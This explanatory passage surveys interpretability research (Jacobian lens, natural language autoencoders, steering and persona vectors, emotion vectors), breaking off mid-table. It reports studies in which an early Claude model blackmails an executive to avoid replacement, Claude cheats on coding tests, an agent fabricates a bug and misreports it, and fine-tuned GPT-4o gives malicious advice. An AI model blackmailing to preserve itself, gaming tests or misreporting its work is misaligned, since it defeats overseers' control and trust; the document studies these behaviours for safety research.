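Finding a circuit that reproduces a behaviour doesn't prove that it is the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. The networks had learned simple logical rules, such as "exactly one of A and B is true". To apply this rule, a network could check that at least one is true but not both, or it could look separately for A without B and B without A. The two methods always give the same answer.

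Looking inside the networks did not yield a single explanation for their behaviour. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm passed the causal tests.

Networks this small may not be typical. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits in real language models were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. That is only partly reassuring, because the decisions people most want explained are often close ones, such as whether to refuse an ambiguous request. The paper also reports that two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting their output to zero and substituting values from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results about whether the same neurons mattered.

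Another reply is that several circuits can be real at once. Claude had both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms for almost every prompt they studied. A graph that shows only one of them is incomplete rather than wrong. The objection also doesn't undermine narrow causal claims. Whatever the complete circuit is, replacing "Texas" with "California" changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento. And if deleting a circuit stops a sparse model from doing a task, the model can't have a second, fully separate circuit that does the task equally well.

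These replies don't help when the differences come from the researchers' own choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices of this kind and found that the evidence for a circuit did not hold up. A test showed that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just harmless different versions of the same computation. If a company filed one of these explanations with a regulator, another competent analyst could have reached a different one from the same model.

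## Translating internal activity into words

Attribution graphs take hours to read, partly because someone has to interpret and label each feature. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 produce words directly. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) turns an activation into a ranked list of words, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns it into a few short paragraphs. Their output is far easier to read than a graph, which also makes it easier to believe without checking.

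### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The J-lens builds on an older tool, the logit lens. A model normally uses its unembedding matrix to turn the final vector into token scores (logits). The logit lens applies that matrix to the vector at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. The highest-scoring tokens suggest what the model was representing at that point.

The logit lens works only if the earlier layer uses roughly the same directions for the same concepts as the final one. Layers near the end of a model do, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The method breaks down in earlier layers. In one comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model needed the intermediate concept "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but produced fragments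 such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier ones.

A variant, the tuned lens, corrects for the differences between layers by training a translation for each one. But each translation is trained to match the model's final prediction, so the tuned lens tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps. On the same prompt, its top word was "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward.

Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the J-lens, measured effects instead. If a number in the residual stream at an early layer changes slightly, the final vector also changes, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with an entry for each pair of an early number and a final one. For each layer ℓ, the J-lens uses an average table:

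J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. E is the average over all these positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by this table, rescale the result ("norm"), and apply the unembedding matrix W and the usual formula for probabilities:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

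If J(ℓ) left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging separates what an activation generally makes a model more likely to say from its effect in one particular text. Suppose an activation for "spider" raises the score of the word "spider" by 2 in each of three texts. In the first text, which is about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 4, but it has no effect on "eight" in the other two. From the first text alone, "eight" would look like the better label. But the average increase is 2 for "spider" and about 1.3 for "eight", so the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

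### Swapping a spider for an ant

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers used the J-lens to find it in the model's middle layers.

To test whether Claude had used "spider", the researchers replaced it with "ant". Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. For example, amounts of 5 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" would become 0.5 and 5. When they made this change at every token, Claude answered 6.

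The "spider" vector might contain a little of "eight", in which case the swap could have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Across their tests, swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it computed the answer.

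On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When the swap fails, the model may not have used the intermediate concept, or the J-lens vector may only roughly match the direction the model used.

### Five properties of a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare these results with global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain conscious thought. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of those processes can read.

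The researchers call their candidate for a workspace in Claude the J-space. It consists of every vector that can be made by adding together positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of activations accounts for at most 10% of their variation at any layer. The researchers claim that a model can report what is in the J-space, control it on request, reason with it, use the same content for many different tasks, and do routine work without it.

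They tested reporting by asking Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped "soccer" for "rugby" in the J-space, Claude said it had thought of rugby. This result follows partly from the method, because the J-lens is designed to find directions that affect what a model says. For a better test, they used concept vectors obtained without the J-lens, by the procedure Lindsey used to get his vector for "bread". They split each vector into its J-space part, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder by the same amount.

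The J-space also seems to matter when Claude detects an injected thought. Attention consists of many components called heads, and some of those in the middle layers are especially good at copying J-space content from one token to another. When the researchers disabled the best 1% of them, Claude's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate.

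To test whether Claude could control its internal activity, the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting. It copied the sentence normally, and "orange" was at the top of the J-lens list. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the list, followed some layers later by "seven".

Claude was worse at keeping a concept out of the J-space. In 40 trials, each with a different concept, the researchers told Claude not to think about the concept while it copied a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. Before Claude's assistant training, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the researchers told Claude to think about the concept. Claude may have noticed its own lapse, but the researchers call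 this reading tentative, because the instruction may have triggered the words whether or not Claude failed.

The spider experiment is the simplest evidence about reasoning. The researchers also built probes for the intermediate concepts in 90 similar questions and split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, even though that part held only 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of cases, but in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed. So even the outside part worked mostly by changing what was in the J-space.

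The J-lens can also follow a longer calculation. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally 49. These steps look more like the school method than those in the attribution graph for 36 + 59. The two results don't conflict, because the J-lens wouldn't show how the model had added 4 and 17.

The evidence that different tasks can use the same content is weaker. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that Claude gave, as expected if separate parts of the network all use the same representation. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the ordinary swap succeeded only 76 times (40%), and a swap of double strength succeeded 101 times (53%). The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space,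 or represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number words.

The clearest test of routine work used eight short passages. One was in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when they asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Claude used information about the language in both tasks, but only answering the questions depended on the J-space.

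### What fails when the J-space is suppressed

The researchers also suppressed much of the J-space at once by removing, at each token, the parts of the activation that lay along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left in place the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that a wrong answer would come from a failure of reasoning and not from an inability to say the right word.

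When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 also did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. It could still classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage, and answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions, which mostly require recall.

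On school maths problems, the suppression hurt Claude's performance much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. This fits the argument by Emmons and colleagues that models need written steps for some hard problems.

These experiments divide tasks into flexible ones that need the J-space and automatic ones that don't. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict which kind any given new task will be. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined in a language model as not needing the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks don't need it would be true by definition. Writing down predictions for a list of new tasks before the experiment would test the theory better.

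### What the lens can miss

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", a trick in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to realise they belong together. The paper describes early methods for longer phrases. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model counting a spider's legs or one reading about eight spiders. Sometimes the top words make no sense.

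In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. Either the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens can't read them. An experiment that didn't use the lens gives some support to the first explanation. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences in which one word was a numerical blend of two countries. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-lens lists begin to make sense, the activation stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This shows that the model's processing changes around that point, but the earlier layers could still contain something it could put into words.

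When a message to Claude said that the writer had taken 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that "all my pain is gone", the J-lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" at the word "is", before Claude had begun to reply. When the dose was 1,000 mg, it showed "safe". A researcher could use the J-lens in the same way to study the chatbot that refused to "kill" a frozen program. If "violence" appeared at "kill", the researcher could remove its vector and see whether the model still refused. If nothing relevant appeared, the researcher would learn less, because a refusal that training had made automatic might not need the J-space.

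### Access is not experience

The word "workspace" raises the question of whether Claude is conscious. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it feels like to have that information. Gurnee and colleagues claim only access and take no position on experience. Experiments can provide evidence against a claim about access. For example, the claim would have been weaker if swapping "spider" for "ant" had never changed an answer. The paper contains no comparable test for experience.

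In one of its experiments, the researchers suppressed part of the J-space and asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness. Claude still wrote fluently, but more mechanically and with much less language about feelings. The same happened when it described someone else opening a letter from a long-lost friend. So Claude needs the J-space to write vividly about anyone's experience. A novelist also needs certain brain areas to describe the grief of a character who doesn't exist, so this result doesn't show that Claude feels what it describes.

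In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, so they are well placed to judge the comparison. They are not entirely independent, though, because they discussed the work with Jack Lindsey while it was in progress, and some of their suggestions became experiments in it. Dehaene also used Claude to help write the first draft of the commentary.

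For example, they asked for evidence of "ignition". When a person looks at a barely visible image, brain activity either dies away or suddenly spreads, with little in between. The closest equivalent in Claude so far is the abrupt switch between two blended countries.

Another of their suggestions led to a test of self-restraint. The researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country. But when asked to name a different one, Claude said "France" about five times as often as it did without the removal. This is good evidence that the J-space has more than one function. If the representation only prepared Claude to say "France", removing it should have made the word easier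 to avoid.

The commentary also lists differences between Claude and the human brain. People can hold about three or four things in working memory, while the J-space has around 25 active vectors at a time. Several vectors often belong to one idea, though, so the gap is smaller than these numbers suggest. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two at a single layer. A bigger difference is that brain activity loops back repeatedly through the same circuits, while a transformer processes each token in one pass through its layers and can loop only by writing a token and reading it again. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

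Dehaene and Naccache go further than the paper on consciousness. For them, being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace, and they expect the puzzle of subjective experience to dissolve once scientists understand the processing well enough. Someone who accepts this theory can treat the J-space as evidence of some degree of consciousness, but someone who is sure that Claude feels nothing could conclude that having a workspace isn't enough. Dehaene and Naccache anticipate this reply in their commentary. The experiments can't settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept every result.

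### How a natural language autoencoder works

A list of single words can't express "the user is probably a nurse and wants a short answer". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to write whole descriptions of activations. Nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train on, so they tested whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

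An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes a description. The reconstructor is a shortened copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, without seeing the original text or the activation, and produces a vector. Training tries to make the vector match the activation, by reducing

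L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, because a language model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as input in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

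After that, the two models trained together without Claude's descriptions. The reconstructor learned in the ordinary way, by correcting its errors, while the verbalizer used reinforcement learning. In the versions for public models, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, and training made the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. An extra penalty helped keep the text readable.

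The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50, while the NLA's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A score of 0 means the description is no more useful than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

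The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% after the warm start to 86% at the end. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of what the descriptions contained, so FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

Independent work would be the best check on all this. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a researcher named Chalnev separately arrived at a very similar design, with a verbalizer, a reconstructor and a warm start. That supports the idea behind NLAs more than the particular findings about Claude. Anthropic has released code for NLAs and the J-lens, along with NLAs for several public models, so outsiders can test both methods without access to Claude.

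### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and test whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Opus 4.6 with the couplet about the carrot, in which an earlier Claude model had chosen the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line. The NLA's description at the line break mentioned rabbits repeatedly. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Claude's activation at the line break.

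In one case, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit didn't reliably give Claude a coherent new plan. The NLA may have been reading a layer where the plan has less influence. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, where earlier research had found the layer that mattered most, replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction consistently produced "mouse".

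The researchers' second experiment is better evidence that the description captured something Claude was using. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. When they edited the description to say that even numbers would be penalised, Claude gave odd numbers more often. The edit replaced only words about reward, so this result avoids a possible objection to the first experiment, that a vector made from text full of mice will naturally make a model say "mouse". The original behaviour was fragile, however, and the researchers say it doesn't seem to be reproducible through Claude's public interface.

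### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, even if they are false. For example, if an activation represents Korean royal history in general, a description that names a particular king may lead the reconstructor to almost the right vector, even if the original text never mentioned him. The reconstructor can also learn to ignore a sentence in the description, and then training doesn't penalize the verbalizer for making that sentence up.

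Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example from the carrot couplet. The NLA's output wrongly described the text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

The two models could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, whereas a code that depended on exact wording should have broken down. So reconstruction seems to rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning, at least with this amount of training.

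A description with a high FVE can also omit something important. In the J-lens experiments, 6% to 7% of a concept's variance accounted for most of the concept's influence on what Claude reported. A description that left out a similarly small part of an activation could still have an FVE above 0.9, even if the missing part determined the answer.

The warm start trains the verbalizer to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases. If those guesses reflect a plausible but mistaken account of how models work, the NLA may repeat it. More training for reconstruction would correct the mistake only if the mistake made the activations harder to rebuild.

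### How to read the descriptions

To measure how often NLAs produce false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Haiku 4.5, check the descriptions against the original text. The Opus 4.6 NLA produced many false claims, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training, but most of these claims were related to the text. Claims about the text's general subject were more often right than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

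On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. One would expect this if the descriptions reflect the activations, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes. They trust a specific claim more when it recurs, and they check it against the original text and with another method. In one audit, an NLA description suggested that Claude had worked out a sum before a calculator tool returned a different answer, and an attribution graph supported this.

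These rules are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what a model believes or intends matter most for explaining a decision, and they can't be checked this way. An NLA could repeat a wrong claim about a motive at ten tokens in a row, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all. For these claims, an edit that changes the decision is much better evidence than repetition.

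### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Its training is supervised, meaning it learns from examples with known answers. Researchers might tell a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the oracle to work out the topic from those activations alone. After its warm start, an NLA doesn't need known answers, so it can train on any text. However, it produces a general description of the activation, while researchers can ask an oracle specific questions.

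The question can also lead the oracle to a wrong answer. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may give a likely answer that doesn't come from the activation. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording the questions raised or lowered the oracles' scores by up to 10%. An NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is therefore better evidence, though NLAs can make things up too.

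The developers of NLAs made this comparison themselves, and they trained their oracles on a single, narrow set of questions. Better training might well reduce both faults. The same team also tried a kind of preparation that takes less compute, in which a model learns to reproduce the words that came just before an activation. Oracles prepared this way were often as good as those that started from an NLA.

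The compute that NLAs require limits how widely researchers can use them. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the step that turns the result into words. An investigator with a long transcript could run the J-lens on all of it and use the NLA only at the few places where an unexpected word appears.

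## Changing a decision from inside

When researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" with the J-lens, or changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an NLA's description, they altered a model's activations to find out what those activations represented. Developers can make similar changes to control a model, for example to make it flatter users less or to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. The simplest method is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the model returns to normal when the developer stops adding the vector, and a lasting change requires training.

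### How steering works

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made steering vectors for 36 traits of writing, such as sarcasm or a formal tone. For each trait, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions that called for it, instructions that ruled it out, and everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model they planned to steer answered the questions under both sets of instructions. The researchers used another model's scores to discard answers that hadn't followed the instructions, then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

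v = h̄(with the trait) − h̄(without the trait)

Here h̄ is the average activation at one layer, over all tokens in the answers. Both groups include answers about coffee, so most of what the activations represent about coffee cancels out, and the difference v should mainly reflect the trait.

To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of v to the residual stream at that layer while the model writes:

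h′ = h + αv

Lindsey used the same formula to inject "bread" into Claude's activations.

As an invented example, suppose a layer computes only three numbers. Formal answers have an average activation of (0.7, 0.1, 0.5) and casual ones (0.3, 0.1, 0.7), so v is (0.4, 0, −0.2). If the model's activation for a new answer is (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) and α is 1, the steered activation is (0.6, 0.6, 0.2).

With α at 0.1, the result is (0.24, 0.6, 0.38), which is close enough to the original that the model will probably write the same answer. With α at 10, it is (4.2, 0.6, −1.6). The later layers may never have received anything like this in training, so the model may repeat itself or write nonsense. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that trait scores rose steadily with positive values of α and that negative values suppressed the traits. Steering could not strengthen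 traits such as dependability as much, because the model already showed them strongly.

Researchers find a suitable strength by trial and error. Subbiah and colleagues first tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers. Among the settings that scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence, they chose the one that produced the strongest trait, then refined the strength in steps of 0.1. The right strength can change as a model learns. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 0.5 for an "evil" vector in later versions of the open model Apertus, but only 0.2 in the earliest ones, which became incoherent at 0.5.

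Some traits are much easier to steer than others. In both models that Subbiah and colleagues tested, bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten easiest, while rhymes and screenplays were among the ten hardest. This makes sense because the method adds the same vector at every token. Formal tone affects every sentence, but a rhyme depends mostly on the last word of a line.

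The vectors were also less reliable outside the setting in which the researchers had made them. A vector tuned on short questions could have quite a different effect when the model wrote an email or a summary. Adding several vectors at once weakened the traits, whichever method the researchers used to combine them.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. They focused on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). Their procedure, which Subbiah and colleagues borrowed, needs only a plain-language description of the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A developer can use a persona vector to measure a trait in a model's activations and then try to change it, whereas a personality questionnaire relies on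 the model's description of itself.

Developers can also use persona vectors to flag training data. They compare the activations for an example answer with those for the answer the model would have given. Suppose the example scores 0.9 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answer scores 0.2. Training on many such examples will probably make the model more sycophantic. Someone still has to check the flagged examples, since an answer that warns about flattery might also score highly.

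If developers can't remove the bad examples, they can try preventative steering. They add the vector for the unwanted trait during training and stop adding it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to change the weights to produce it.

In earlier tests of preventative steering, models kept their scores on MMLU, the exam-style test. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether the method changed how often models refused harmful requests. They trained three models on examples of hallucination while adding the hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3, then tested them with the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

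| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, strength 0 | Harmful requests that succeeded, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Without steering, training had raised the models' trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The vector therefore reduced hallucination only partly and had a much larger, unintended effect on refusals.

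This apparently beneficial side effect may come mostly from the vector limiting damage done by the training. Without steering, the Llama model complied with 61% of the harmful requests after training on hallucination and with 8% after training on sycophancy, so training on hallucination seems to have weakened refusals by itself.

The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the success rate of HarmBench requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests from another benchmark, XSTest, fell slightly. In the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench rate ended where it had started, but XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues trained each model only once at each strength, so some of the smaller changes may be chance. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of runs, so a developer who checked only those scores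 would have missed the changes in compliance with unsafe requests.

Tang and colleagues also tried ordinary steering, subtracting the vectors from the original models as they ran. This reduced both traits to below 6%, but the original models had shown them only 4% to 34% of the time. In one case, subtracting the hallucination vector at strength 3 lowered Llama's coherence score to 40%.

### The persona behind broad misbehaviour

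In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and found that training on bad advice had the same effect. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

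The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after this kind of training. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each one. For the features that caused the most misbehaviour, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They found ten features that could produce misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o and suppress them in the misaligned versions.

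The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks that told the model to play a character, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. They think GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that training it on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice, who also behave badly in other ways.

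The written reasoning of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, fits this explanation. After OpenAI rewarded it for writing insecure code, it sometimes mentioned having a "bad boy persona".

The toxic persona feature was probably one of several that contributed to the misalignment, because none of the misaligned models had a pattern of misbehaviour that matched any single feature. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering it with a feature for sarcasm and satire did.

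The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. This result is more encouraging for sparse autoencoders than their record against simpler probes. Wang and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders led them to useful hypotheses faster than simpler methods did. But they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that reliably produced it.

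Reversing the misalignment took surprisingly little training. The researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. However, this model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing what the model had learned.

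This remedy was ordinary training and didn't use the features, so a developer who had noticed the problem could have applied it without knowing about the toxic persona feature.

### Desperation and calm

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) made vectors for 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding". Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each emotion, then recorded its activations as it read the stories.

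To check that the vectors responded to more than emotional words, the researchers wrote a message in which a user said how much Tylenol they had taken and asked for advice, then changed only the dose. As the dose became more dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

The team then tested Claude's decisions. In one scenario, Claude played an email assistant at a company that was about to replace it, and learned from the company's emails that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Its "desperate" activity rose sharply as it reasoned about how little time it had left and decided to blackmail the executive. Blackmail became more common when the researchers steered with "desperate" and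 less common when they steered with "calm".

Strengthening an emotion did not always make the same behaviour more common. A moderate increase in "anger" led to more blackmail, but with a large increase, Claude told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervousness" also increased blackmail, possibly because it made Claude less hesitant.

Another experiment gave Claude programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. When the researchers reduced "calm", Claude wrote agitated reasoning in capitals. When they increased "desperate", it cheated just as much, but some of its reasoning read as composed and methodical. An investigator who read only the chain of thought might have missed the influence, as with the hints that models followed without mentioning them.

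These results concern how the representations function and, as Anthropic points out, are not evidence that Claude feels desperate or anything else. The vectors also follow whichever character is relevant at the moment. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, its "afraid" activity can reflect the child's fear.

Anthropic still uses the disputed term "functional emotions". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that an emotion in an animal reorganises its processing by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and changing motivation, whereas the vectors only represent emotional concepts. The point about motivation is debatable, because steering with pleasant emotions did change which tasks Claude preferred. But these experiments don't show that "desperate" narrowed Claude's attention, so the more cautious term "emotion concepts", used in *Functional Emotion Without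 Character* (2026), fits the evidence better.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotions. Characters in stories are usually desperate because they have few options and little time, so the "desperate" vector may represent that kind of situation rather than the emotion. Researchers could test this with stories about calm people in hopeless situations and desperate people in easy ones. If the vector represents a lack of options, a developer might get better results by giving the model an honest way to report that a task is impossible than by making it calmer.

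### Training on reflections the model never writes

A developer who relies on steering has to keep adding the vector for as long as the model is in use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes counterfactual reflection training, a way to make a lasting change. Gurnee and colleagues had found that Claude's silent reasoning uses representations of things it might say. If so, teaching Claude what to say about a situation might change how it reasons there, even when nobody asks it to say anything.

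The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks of the kind they use for reinforcement learning. They interrupted it at a random turn and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" In some cases Claude had already done something wrong, such as disabling a function to silence a failing test.

The original model then wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs. To help it, the researchers showed it 20 principles from the document that describes how Claude should behave. They removed the principles from the final training examples, so the new model had to learn to write similar reflections from the task and the question alone. Training adjusted the weights only to make the reflection more likely and never rewarded better behaviour on the task itself.

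In the tests, nobody interrupted the model, and it wrote no reflections. The first test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. Claude had to continue each transcript with a short progress report. Another model scored each report's dishonesty from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07.

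The second test had 100 scenarios in which Claude's instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden deceptive purpose. For example, a legal assistant was supposed to exaggerate a client's risks so the client would pay more. A score of 1 meant Claude promoted the hidden purpose, and 0 meant it refused and told the user. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

After the training, the J-lens showed words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more often while Claude read the test scenarios. To test whether these representations caused the improvement, the researchers ablated the J-lens vectors for the ethics and reflection words that had become more active. They did the same to the original model for comparison.

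| Test | Original model | Original, vectors ablated | Trained model | Trained, vectors ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
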